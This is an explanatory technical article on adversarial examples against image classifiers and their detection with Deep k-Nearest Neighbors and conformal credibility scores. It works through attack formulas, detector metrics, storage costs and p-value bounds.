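# Detecting adversarial examples with hidden-layer representations and training labels: Deep k-Nearest Neighbors and related confidence scores

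## Why a network's own confidence misses adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. The change to a photograph can be too small for a person to notice, yet a classifier that labelled the original correctly will give the altered copy a different label, often with a probability close to 100%. Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to the effect in image recognition in 2014. Adversarial examples matter wherever someone gains from fooling a classifier, as in malware detection or face recognition.

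One family of defences leaves the trained network unchanged and tries to detect adversarial examples as they arrive. These defences compare the network's hidden-layer representations of a new input with those of labelled training data, score how well they agree, and treat inputs with low scores as suspect. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) proposed the best-known of these defences, DkNN, a classifier that finds the input's nearest training examples at every layer.

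On ordinary inputs, the probability a network assigns to its own answer is a fairly good guide to whether the answer can be trusted, but on adversarial inputs it can be worse than chance. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors and related confidence scores are needed for this reason.

### Layers, representations and softmax confidence

A deep neural network is a stack of $l$ layers, each of which takes the output of the layer below as its input:

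$$f(x) = f_{l-1}(f_{l-2}(\dots f_0(x)))$$

A typical layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights and applies a simple non-linear function. The resulting vector is the layer's representation of the input, and its entries are the layer's activations. In an image classifier, early representations typically encode shapes and colours, later ones encode parts of objects, and the last ones are abstract enough for a simple rule to separate the classes.

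Near the top the network produces one number per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$, which can take any value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

The network predicts the class with the largest $p_j$, and that value is the softmax confidence. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so softmax confidence depends only on how far the top logit leads the others. The formula doesn't measure whether the input resembles anything in the training data. Papernot and McDaniel point out that even an equal split between two classes is hard to interpret, because the input may be ambiguous or the network may be extrapolating to something unlike its training examples.

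Such splits are rare in practice. Training pushes the correct class's score further above the others, and in well-trained networks the gap is so wide that the highest probability is usually close to 1. *ADS-C* (2026) reports a median softmax confidence above 0.99999 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes.

### The perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input $x' = x + \delta$ that is close to a correctly classified input $x$ but that the network assigns to another class. Closeness is usually defined by a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, which lets the attacker use any $\delta$ whose size, in a stated norm, is at most $\varepsilon$. Most of what follows uses two norms.

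- The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. The attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than $\varepsilon$.
- The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. The attacker may change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these to run from 0 to 1. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon = 8/255$, about 0.031, lets a stored value of 120 move anywhere between 112 and 128. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, three for each of its 32 × 32 pixels. If the attacker shifts every value by the full 8 steps, the $\ell_2$ length of the change is $0.031 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$. Changing a single value from 0 to 255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of only 1, but the $\ell_\infty$ size is also 1, over thirty times the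 budget. A figure for $\varepsilon$ therefore means little without the norm and the pixel scale. Both norms are only rough stand-ins for whether a person would see the same picture.

Whether a network misclassifies an altered image depends far more on the direction of the change than on its size. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, note that networks misclassify adversarial images much more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial change.

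### Three standard attacks

An attacker who has the network's weights can find a good direction in which to change the input by using gradients, as training does. Training computes the gradient of a loss $J$, usually $-\log p_y$ for the correct class $y$, and adjusts the weights to lower $J$. The attacker instead holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise $J$.

**The fast gradient sign method (FGSM)** takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, move every pixel by exactly $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of the gradient:

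$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

**The basic iterative method (BIM)** takes many small steps of this kind, clipping the pixel values after each one to keep the image within $\varepsilon$ of the original. **Projected gradient descent (PGD)** is essentially the same procedure, but it usually starts from a random point within $\varepsilon$ of the original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD 100,000 times on individual images and kept reaching nearly the same loss, so they treat it as about the strongest attack that uses only gradients.

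**The Carlini-Wagner attack** has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that works. In the $\ell_2$ version, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, pick a wrong class $t$ and minimise

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\big)$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second falls until the logit of class $t$ exceeds all the others by $\kappa$, then stays constant. A search over $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The parameter $\kappa$ controls how confident the network becomes in the wrong label. At $\kappa = 0$ the attack stops as soon as the label flips, and at higher values it continues until class $t$ leads by a larger margin.

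### Why the wrong answer can look more certain

The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a common example in which a network labels a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence and a slightly perturbed copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute such results to these networks being close to linear. Suppose the lead of one class over another is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average magnitude $m$. If the attacker changes every pixel by $\varepsilon$, choosing each direction so that all the changes push the lead the same way, the lead shifts by $\varepsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$.

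For example, suppose a two-class linear model takes the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, every weight has magnitude 0.05, and the correct class leads by 2, which softmax converts to 88% confidence. An attack with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ shifts the lead by $0.031 \times 0.05 \times 3072 \approx 4.8$, so the wrong class now leads by 2.8, with 94% confidence. Random noise of the same size per pixel would typically shift the lead by about 0.09, because it mostly cancels out.

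Deep networks aren't linear, but Carlini and Wagner found that the target class's logit rises almost linearly along the straight line from a clean image to its adversarial version. Nothing makes it level off after the image crosses the boundary between the classes. FGSM and PGD also continue past the boundary, because the loss $-\log p_y$ keeps growing after the label has flipped. They use the rest of the perturbation budget to push the probability of the correct class towards zero, which raises the total probability of the other classes.

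The measured confidences fit this account. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM with a large $\varepsilon$ of 0.25 and made one network misclassify 89.4% of the perturbed images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. They ran the same attack on a radial basis function (RBF) network, an older design whose output is high only close to a stored centre point and falls off with distance. It misclassified 55.4% of the images, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, against 60.6% on clean test images. The RBF network was a poor classifier, and attempts to build deep versions went badly. Still, the comparison suggests that confident error comes from how a model extrapolates rather than being unavoidable in classification. Results on random noise, an out-of-distribution input (one of a kind that the training data do not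 contain), also support this explanation. An ordinary MNIST network gave some digit a probability above 50% on 98.35% of noise images, at 92.8% average confidence.

How confident a network is in its wrong answer depends on the attack, so Papernot and McDaniel overgeneralize when they write that networks are more confident in the wrong class on adversarial examples than in the right class on legitimate ones. A Carlini-Wagner example at $\kappa = 0$ sits at the boundary, where the top two classes are almost tied. *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (2022) shows that confidence also varies in tree ensembles, where the closest adversarial examples had predicted probabilities near 0.5, while somewhat larger changes, still tiny to the eye, produced very confident errors. *SoundBreak* (2026) attacks models that combine audio, video and text by changing only the audio. One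 of its attacks succeeded 96% of the time, while average confidence fell only from 0.930 to 0.850. The attacker can therefore largely choose how confident the wrong answer looks, which makes softmax confidence a poor way to detect adversarial examples.

### Classifying correctly and rejecting

A defender can aim at two different things. One is a robust classifier, which gives the perturbed panda the label "panda". Mądry and colleagues state this as a game in which the attacker picks the worst perturbation within the budget and the defender picks the network parameters $\theta$ that do best against it:

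$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} J(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

They approximate the solution by training on PGD examples. In 2017 this gave more than 89% accuracy under their strongest attacks on MNIST but only 46% on CIFAR-10.

The other aim is to detect adversarial examples without having to classify them correctly. A detector computes a score for each input and rejects the input when the score passes a threshold, perhaps referring it to a person. An attacker then has to produce both a wrong label and a score that looks normal. The detector also rejects some clean inputs. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, observe that most attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, and they examine ten proposals for detecting them instead.

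### How to measure a detector

For a given threshold, the detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean inputs that it rejects. Judging a detector requires both rates, since a detector that rejects everything has a 100% detection rate. When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. If 100 inputs in 100,000 are adversarial, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate catches 95 of them and raises 4,995 false alarms, so about 2% of its alarms are real.

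Moving the threshold to detect more adversarial examples also raises the false-alarm rate. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes this trade-off in one number, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen clean input as more normal than a randomly chosen adversarial one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. A detector with a high AUROC can still have a poor detection rate at the low false-alarm rates that a working system needs.

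Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested softmax confidence on 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10. On clean images, it separated correct predictions from mistakes well, with an AUROC of 0.920. For separating clean images from PGD-attacked ones, its AUROC was 0.370 at a budget of 2/255, 0.105 at 4/255 and 0.023 at 8/255. The last figure means that in roughly 98 of 100 random pairs of one clean and one attacked image, the attacked image had the higher confidence.

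One could reverse the rule and reject inputs on which the network's confidence is too high. This would work very well against this particular attack, but an attacker who knew the rule could easily evade it by stopping the attack earlier.

### Attackers who know about the detector

That weakness is why researchers test detectors twice. In the easier test, the attacker targets only the classifier, a setting that *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) calls "defense-unaware". In the harder test, the attacker knows the defence and designs an adaptive attack against both the classifier and the detector, usually by adding a term to the loss that rewards a normal-looking detector score. Carlini and Wagner bypassed all the detectors in their 2017 survey by choosing a suitable loss for each defence.

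Kalita and Singh give a small worked case with a detector that checks whether a prediction survives mild edits such as a two-degree rotation or JPEG compression. Their attacker maximises the classification loss minus $\lambda$ times the instability of the prediction under those edits. At a budget of 4/255 on four of the networks, they found:

| Weight $\lambda$ on fooling the detector | Attacks that change the label | Detector's AUROC |
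|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the detector) | 98% | 0.81 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.09 |

The AUROC of 0.09 alone makes the defense look worse than it is, because only 6% of those attacks changed the label, so most of the images that evaded the detector didn't help the attacker. The middle row is more worrying for a defender. AUROC doesn't measure how often an attack fools both the classifier and the detector, which is what matters. Kalita and Singh tested only this one adaptive objective and don't claim robustness based on it.

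### Nearest neighbours as another source of evidence

After training, a network computes softmax confidence without referring back to the training data, whereas the k-nearest-neighbour method relies almost entirely on that data. It stores the labelled examples, measures the distance (usually Euclidean) from a new input to each of them, and predicts the most common label among the $k$ closest. With $k = 5$ and neighbours labelled cat, cat, dog, cat and cat, the prediction is "cat", supported by four of the five labels. A small $k$ makes the method sensitive to a few odd or mislabelled examples, while a large $k$ blurs the boundaries between classes.

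Distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to whether two images have similar meanings. Shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels changes most of its values but not what it shows, and distances between vectors with thousands of entries tend to be similar. Distances between a network's representations are more useful, because training has pulled images of the same class together there. In either space, though, every input has $k$ nearest neighbours, however far away they are, so neighbours with matching labels don't prove that the input is close to any of them.

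The choice of layer also matters for adversarial examples. The perturbed panda is very close to the original panda in pixel space but ends up among the gibbons at the output. Papernot and McDaniel reason that some layer in between must have moved it from the pandas to the gibbons, and that the labels of its neighbours should change along the way. DkNN therefore searches for neighbours at every layer.

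## Finding the nearest training examples at every layer

To set up DkNN, the defender trains a network in the usual way, then runs every training example through it once and stores the output of each layer next to the example's label. After that, Papernot and McDaniel process a new input $x$ as follows:

1. Run $x$ through the network and keep its representation $f_\lambda(x)$ at every layer $\lambda$.
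2. At each layer, find the $k$ training examples whose stored representations are most similar to $f_\lambda(x)$.
3. Collect the labels of those $k$ examples in a multi-set $\Omega_\lambda$, which is a set that keeps count of repeats.

The algorithm searches each layer separately, so a training image can be a neighbour at one layer and not at the next. A network with $l$ layers yields $l \times k$ labels. The rest of the algorithm turns these labels into a prediction and a credibility score.

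The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity depends on the directions of two vectors but not on their lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 1, the maximum, although the Euclidean distance between them is 5. If all vectors have length 1, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance rank neighbours in the same order.

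Other researchers had already fitted linear classifiers and support vector machines to hidden layers. Papernot and McDaniel preferred nearest neighbours because the method links a prediction to particular training examples that a person can inspect.

In an invented example with $k = 5$, a four-layer network receives a handwritten 4 and an adversarial copy that it classifies as a 9.

| Layer | Neighbours' labels, clean image | Neighbours' labels, adversarial copy |
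|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 4, 4, 9, 7 | 4, 4, 4, 9, 7 |
| 2 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 9 | 4, 4, 9, 9, 9 |
| 3 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 9, 9, 9, 9 |
| 4 (output) | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 |

All five neighbours at the output layer are labelled 9, so only the lower layers provide evidence against that prediction.

### Why the labels should change between layers

Papernot and McDaniel expect this pattern because some layer must have moved the image from its true class to the wrong one. In *How to know when machine learning does not know*, Papernot and Frosst describe an interactive demonstration in which the reader gradually strengthens an attack on a three-layer network. The input moves towards training points of the wrong class first at the output layer, then at the middle layer, and finally at the first layer.

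The argument establishes that the representation moves somewhere in the network, but not that the neighbours had the right labels to begin with. The first layer's output is still close to raw pixels and is a similarly weak guide to meaning, so even a clean image can have neighbours from several classes there. In Papernot and McDaniel's networks, the number of different labels among a clean image's neighbours falls from the early layers to the late ones. Some disagreement is therefore normal, and DkNN has to judge whether a new input has more of it than clean inputs usually do. Ordinary misclassifications can produce the same pattern as attacks, so label changes are better evidence that the prediction is wrong than that someone tampered with the input.

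Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured where in a network the effect of an attack grows. They compared each clean image with an altered version and computed $d_k$, the average squared change per activation at stage $k$. The growth from one stage to the next is then

$$A_k = \frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k + \epsilon_A}$$

where $\epsilon_A$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They tested two networks from each of two common families, ResNet and VGG, on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. For every stage they set an upper limit on normal growth, using harmless edits such as cropping, flipping and random noise. Growth exceeded the limit at one or more stages for 87.5% of attacked images, against 3.6% of harmlessly edited ones. On average, the largest $A_k$ made up 70% of the total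 over all stages.

In ten of the twelve combinations of network and dataset, the largest growth occurred most often either at the last block of convolutional layers or at the step to the logits. This fits the account that later layers amplify a small change. In the two VGG networks on ImageNet, however, the largest growth occurred most often between the input and the first stage.

Neither finding shows what happens to the neighbours, because scaling the activations changes $A_k$ but not cosine similarity. For example, a layer that multiplied all its inputs by ten would have an $A_k$ of about 100 and leave the nearest neighbours unchanged. The VGG result is a reason to check a particular network's early layers before relying on them, but it doesn't prove that the neighbours in those layers change class.

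### Whether early layers are hard to move

If an attacker could make the first layer's representation resemble the wrong class, the later layers would tend to follow, since each computes its output from the layer below. The neighbours would then agree on the wrong label at every layer. The check therefore depends on the early layers' output being hard to change with a small perturbation. Papernot and McDaniel give two reasons to expect this. Early layers respond to low-level features such as edges and colours, so changing their output should require visible changes to the picture. An attacker who has to change the first layer's output also can't use the layers above it to amplify the change.

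The linear arithmetic behind confident errors supports the same conclusion. Each unit in the first layer of Papernot and McDaniel's MNIST network takes input from a patch of only 64 pixels. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and an average weight of 0.05, an attacker can shift such a unit by about $0.031 \times 0.05 \times 64 \approx 0.1$, compared with 4.8 for a linear model that adds up 3,072 values. Units with fewer inputs usually have larger weights, so the real gap is smaller, but the attacker still has fewer pixels to change in a small patch.

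More direct evidence comes from Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, who attacked hidden layers instead of labels. They took a source image and an unrelated guide image, chose a layer $k$, and solved

$$\min_{x'} \|f_k(x') - f_k(x_{\text{guide}})\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x_{\text{source}}\|_\infty < \delta$$

The altered image looks like the source to a person, but its representation at layer $k$ is close to that of the guide. A $\delta$ of 10 steps out of 255 was enough to achieve this at most layers. At the last hidden layer of Caffenet, an ImageNet network, 71% of the altered images had exactly the same three nearest neighbours as their guides. At least two neighbours were the same for 95% of the images, so checking neighbours at that layer alone would offer almost no protection.

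Sabour and colleagues needed a larger $\delta$ only for layers close to the input, where the match to the guide was also worse. When they targeted the third convolutional layer and reconstructed an image from its representation, they got a mixture of source and guide. Early layers are therefore harder to manipulate, but it isn't clear that this difficulty is enough for a defence. Sabour and colleagues mostly paired images at random, whereas an attacker who only needs some wrong class can choose a guide that already resembles the source at the first layer.

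### Storage and the cost of exact search

DkNN keeps a copy of the training set at every layer, which takes a lot of space. Take 60,000 images, the size of the MNIST training set, and one layer with 10,000 activations stored at four bytes each:

$$60{,}000 \times 10{,}000 \times 4 \text{ bytes} = 2.4 \text{ GB}$$

The standard version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so storing a layer of the same width would take about 51 GB. Early layers in ImageNet networks are much wider because they process larger images. The first convolutional layer of ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, outputs 64 maps of 112 × 112 values, or 802,816 activations per image. Storing its activations for the whole training set would take about 4.1 TB.

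The MNIST network that Papernot and McDaniel used has four layers, which output 12,544, 3,200, 128 and 10 activations per image. Storing these activations for the whole training set takes 3.8 GB, and the first layer accounts for 79% of that. Leaving out the first layer would save the most space, but an adversarial image should be closest to its true class in that layer.

Exact search compares the new input with every stored representation. For this network, that takes about 950 million multiplications per input, roughly 110 times as many as the network needs to classify the image (fewer than 9 million). A modern graphics processor can handle this for MNIST. But the number of multiplications grows in proportion to both the number of training images and the width of the layers, so at ImageNet's scale exact search over early layers becomes impractical for most uses.

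### Locality-sensitive hashing

Papernot and McDaniel use locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) to avoid comparing each input with every stored representation. Their version of LSH comes from *Practical and Optimal LSH for Angular Distance* (Andoni, Indyk and colleagues, 2015). A hash function assigns each vector to a bucket, and it is locality-sensitive if nearby vectors are more likely to share a bucket than distant ones. Formally, two vectors at a distance of at most $r_1$ share a bucket with probability at least $p_1$, and two vectors at a distance of at least $r_2$ share one with probability at most $p_2$, where $r_1 < r_2$ and $p_1 > p_2$. The defender sorts all the stored representations into buckets in advance. When an input arrives, the defender searches only that input's bucket and computes exact similarities for the few candidates there.

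Andoni and colleagues use cross-polytope hashing, which scales a vector to length 1, rotates it at random and returns the closest coordinate axis together with its sign. If the rotated vector is (0.2, −0.9, 0.4), the bucket is "second axis, negative". Every vector gets the same rotation, so vectors that point in similar directions often end up at the same axis. For large $d$, two vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, at distance $\tau$ from each other, share a bucket with a probability of roughly

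$$d^{\,-\tau^2/(4-\tau^2)}$$

The exponent is $-1$ for vectors at right angles ($\tau = \sqrt{2}$), which is typical of unrelated random vectors, and $-1/7$ at half that distance. *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) contrasts this method with spherical LSH, which has similar theoretical guarantees, but computing one of its hashes takes longer than searching through a million points.

A single hash function separates near vectors from distant ones only roughly, so the method combines several. Suppose near vectors share a bucket half the time and unrelated ones 1% of the time. If a match requires agreement on two independent hash functions, these probabilities fall to 25% and 0.01%. With ten tables built this way, a near vector matches the query in at least one table with probability $1 - 0.75^{10} \approx 94\%$, and an unrelated vector does so with probability about 0.1%. A search through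 60,000 mostly unrelated training images therefore examines about 60 of them.

Approximate search sometimes misses a neighbour. Andoni and colleagues tuned their search to find the true nearest neighbour at least 90% of the time. On random vectors with 128 dimensions, it was 76 times faster than exact search over about a million points and about 700 times faster over 268 million. A miss probably matters little to DkNN when $k$ is large, because the next-nearest example takes the missing one's place and often has the same label. The speed-ups may not hold for early layers, which have around a hundred times as many dimensions.

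Hashing also doesn't reduce storage, and in these experiments the tables roughly doubled it. Yun and colleagues store no training examples. They train small networks to reconstruct earlier layers from the last hidden one, then combine the reconstruction errors with a test of how stable the output is. For a CIFAR-10 network, the additional parts have 2.59 million parameters, about 10 MB. However, this detector provides no neighbours to help explain why an input was rejected.

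### Choosing k and the layers

Papernot and McDaniel chose $k = 75$ by grid search, trying a range of values and keeping the best. They used this value at every layer and on all three datasets: MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs in 43 classes). For the MNIST network, this gives 300 neighbour labels per image.

A large $k$ gives a finer measure of agreement, since 75 labels can split in many more ways than five. But it also includes examples further from the input, and eventually some must come from other classes because the right class has too few. A class with 50 training images, for example, can supply at most 50 of 75 neighbors. The best $k$ therefore depends on how many examples each class has, and 75 isn't a sensible default for every dataset.

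Using every layer is simple when there are four or five, but a network with a hundred layers requires choosing which ones to use, and many of its neighbouring layers have similar outputs. Each layer also contributes the same number of labels however informative it is, so ten late layers would outweigh one early layer, even though the early layer is the most likely to reveal an attack.

DkNN's similarity search also depends on how the network was trained. Papernot and Frosst report experiments with an extra term in the training loss that controls how much the classes mix in the hidden layers. Encouraging the classes to mix improved the search more than separating them did, although one might expect well-separated classes to give the most useful neighbours. They suggest that a network trained this way may place unfamiliar inputs further from the training data, because those inputs share none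 of the features specific to a class.

On clean test images, replacing the network's own prediction with DkNN's made almost no difference to accuracy:

| Dataset | Network alone | With DkNN |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| SVHN | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| GTSRB | 93.4% | 93.6% |

The loss on MNIST is about nine images out of more than 9,000, and the gains on the other two datasets are too small to show that DkNN is the better classifier. But consulting neighbours at every layer, including early layers where the neighbours have mixed labels, didn't meaningfully reduce accuracy. All three networks were small, with three convolutional layers each, so these results may not hold for large networks or for datasets with hundreds of classes.

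### Neighbours as explanations

The neighbours are training examples, so a person can inspect them to see what the network treats as similar to the input. Papernot and Frosst suggest that a doctor could look at the patient records closest to a new case before deciding whether to trust an automated diagnosis. Someone investigating a wrong prediction could also check the input's neighbours for training examples that an attacker had planted.

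Papernot and McDaniel tried this on a case that Pierre Stock and Moustapha Cissé had found while studying bias in image classifiers. A ResNet trained on ImageNet labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball", which raised the suspicion that the network associated the sport with skin colour. The ten nearest training images showed seven black and three white basketball players. Many also showed a ball of similar colour in the air, often near the top of the picture. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the football, the prediction changed to "racket", and the nearest neighbours were all white tennis players on green backgrounds, dressed in white and with a hand raised, much like Obama in the photograph. They concluded that the ball had contributed to the first prediction, and noted that this doesn't rule out a role for skin colour.

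The crop is better evidence than the neighbours because it changed the input and the prediction changed with it, although it altered the picture's framing as well as removing the ball. The neighbours show only that the images have several things in common, and they can't separate the ball's effect from that of the pose, the background or the player's skin. Seven black players out of ten would also mean little if about 70% of ImageNet's basketball pictures showed black players, and Papernot and McDaniel don't report the actual percentage.

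The search was also narrower than the full algorithm. It used only the last hidden layer and only training images from the class the network had predicted, so every neighbour of the "basketball" photograph had to be a basketball picture. It could not show whether images from another class were closer, or whether earlier layers supported a different label. Measuring how much skin colour matters would require many photographs that vary one feature at a time, for example black and white people in the same pose with the same ball.

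## Turning neighbour labels into confidence and credibility

Some disagreement among the neighbours' labels is normal, so Papernot and McDaniel use conformal prediction to compare the disagreement for each input with that for clean images. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed this statistical method from the late 1990s.

### Ranking an input against clean examples

Conformal prediction starts from a nonconformity measure, a function that returns a high number when a label fits an input badly. Almost any function can serve as this measure. For example, *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) uses one minus the softmax probability of the label.

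The original version of the method retrains the model for every new input, which is far too slow for a deep network. Papernot and McDaniel use the inductive version, which trains the network once and sets aside some labelled clean examples as a calibration set. It then works as follows:

1. Compute the nonconformity of each calibration example with its true label.
2. Compute the nonconformity of the new input with each candidate label in turn.
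3. For each candidate label, find the share of calibration examples whose nonconformity is at least as high. This share is the label's empirical p-value.

A p-value of 0.01 means that 1% of the calibration examples fit their true labels at least as badly as the new input fits the candidate label.

The method assumes that the calibration examples and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. With nine calibration examples, a new input paired with its true label is one of ten exchangeable examples, so it has a one in ten chance of being the most nonconforming. This holds even with a poor network or a crude nonconformity measure, although either makes the p-values less useful.

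The p-values also give a prediction set, which contains every label whose p-value is above a chosen level $t$. With $t = 0.1$, the set includes the true label for at least about 90% of clean inputs. This percentage is the set's coverage.

Training examples can't serve as calibration examples because DkNN stores every training image, so the nearest neighbour of a training image would be the image itself at every layer. Its nonconformity would be too low, and ordinary new images would look suspicious by comparison. Papernot and McDaniel took calibration images from the test set, using grid search to choose the number: 750 for both MNIST and SVHN, and 850 for GTSRB because it has more classes. A larger calibration set gives finer p-values but leaves fewer labelled images for other uses.

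### The formulas

In DkNN, the nonconformity of input $x$ with label $j$ is the number of neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label:

$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\lambda} \big|\{\, i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \neq j \,\}\big|$$

Here $\Omega_\lambda$ is the multi-set of neighbour labels at layer $\lambda$. The result lies between 0, when every neighbour has label $j$, and $l \times k$, when none does. Let $A$ be the list of nonconformity values for the calibration set. The p-value of label $j$ is then

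$$p_j(x) = \frac{|\{\alpha \in A : \alpha \geq \alpha(x, j)\}|}{|A|}$$

DkNN computes three outputs from the p-values:

$$\text{prediction} = \arg\max_j \, p_j(x)$$

$$\text{credibility} = \max_j \, p_j(x)$$

$$\text{confidence} = 1 - \max_{j \neq \text{prediction}} p_j(x)$$

DkNN predicts the label with the most neighbours over all layers, because a label's p-value never increases with its nonconformity. Calibration therefore affects the scores but not the prediction, except when p-values tie, which Papernot and McDaniel report is rare in practice. A tie occurs, for example, when every label has a higher nonconformity than any calibration example. All the p-values are then 0, and a detector would reject the input whatever its label.

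### A worked example

Suppose a four-layer network with $k = 75$ receives an image of a handwritten digit, and DkNN finds these neighbours:

| Layer | Neighbours labelled "6" | Neighbours labelled "5" | Other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 40 | 30 | 5 |
| 3 | 15 | 55 | 5 |
| 4 (output) | 2 | 73 | 0 |
| Total | 117 | 168 | 15 |

Of the 300 neighbours, 168 have the label "5" and 117 have the label "6", so $\alpha(x, 5) = 300 - 168 = 132$ and $\alpha(x, 6) = 300 - 117 = 183$. Every other label has a nonconformity of at least 285.

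Suppose that 9 of the 750 calibration images have a nonconformity of 132 or more, that 3 of them reach 183, and that none reaches 285. Then

$$p_5 = \frac{9}{750} = 0.012, \qquad p_6 = \frac{3}{750} = 0.004$$

and the other p-values are 0. DkNN predicts "5" with a credibility of 0.012 and a confidence of $1 - 0.004 = 0.996$.

A person looking at the table would suspect that someone had altered a 6, because the labels change from "6" to "5" between the first layer and the last. DkNN's score doesn't account for this change across layers. If every layer had 42 neighbours labelled "5" and 33 with other labels, $\alpha(x, 5)$ would still be 132.

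### Why confidence stays high when credibility falls

Confidence rises as the runner-up label fits worse, so it is high in the example, where both labels fit badly. Credibility is low because it depends on how well the predicted label fits.

Confidence is high for almost any input when clean images usually have neighbours that agree. Two labels can't both have more than half of the 300 neighbours, so the runner-up's nonconformity is always at least 150. In the example, only 9 calibration images have a nonconformity of 132 or more, so at most 9 reach 150, and the runner-up's p-value can't exceed $9/750 = 0.012$. Confidence is therefore at least 0.988 for every input, including random noise, whereas credibility can take any value from 0 to 1.

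Consistent with this, Papernot and McDaniel observed high confidence on a large majority of their inputs, while credibility varied on both ordinary test images and out-of-distribution ones. A detector should therefore put its threshold on credibility, because a threshold on confidence would reject inputs that two labels fit about equally well and miss inputs that no label fits.

Neither number is the probability that the prediction is right. Probabilities over all the labels would add up to 1, but the p-values in the example add up to only 0.016. Low credibility means that an input is unusual, and most unusual clean inputs still get the right label. If nonconformity values rarely tie, the true label's p-value is spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 on clean data, so about half of all clean inputs have a credibility below 0.5. With DkNN's 99.1% accuracy on MNIST, at least 98% of the predictions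 in that half would be correct. Papernot and McDaniel nevertheless take it as a sign of good calibration if accuracy rises in step with credibility, so that predictions with a credibility near 0.5 are right about half the time.

### How many clean inputs a threshold rejects

Suppose a detector rejects every input with a credibility of at most $t$. Exchangeability then limits the share of clean inputs that it rejects.

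Let $y$ be the true label of a clean input $x$, and let $n$ be the number of calibration examples. Credibility is the largest p-value, so it is at least $p_y(x)$. If the detector rejects $x$, then $p_y(x) \leq t$ as well, which means that at most $tn$ calibration examples have a nonconformity as high as $\alpha(x, y)$. The input is therefore among the $\lfloor tn \rfloor + 1$ most nonconforming of the $n + 1$ examples, where $\lfloor tn \rfloor$ is $tn$ rounded down. Every example is equally likely to occupy any place in that order, so

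$$P(\text{credibility} \leq t) \;\leq\; P(p_y(x) \leq t) \;\leq\; \frac{\lfloor tn \rfloor + 1}{n + 1}$$

With 750 calibration images and $t = 0.1$, the limit is $76/751$, or 10.1%, which is slightly above $t$ because DkNN's p-value leaves out the new input. Many other versions of conformal prediction add 1 to both the numerator and the denominator, which lowers the limit to $t$. Ties in nonconformity can only lower the share that the detector rejects.

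Credibility is at most $t$ exactly when no label's p-value is above $t$, so the detector rejects the inputs whose prediction set is empty. *Conformal Robust Set Estimation* mentions earlier classifiers that use an empty set to mark atypical inputs.

The 10.1% is an upper limit. The actual rate can be lower because a wrong label may fit a clean input well enough to keep its credibility high, in which case the detector accepts a mistake instead of raising a false alarm. This makes little difference for an accurate classifier with few ties, and the detector will reject close to 10% of clean inputs. A defender has to measure how many clean inputs a threshold of 0.1 rejects on real data.

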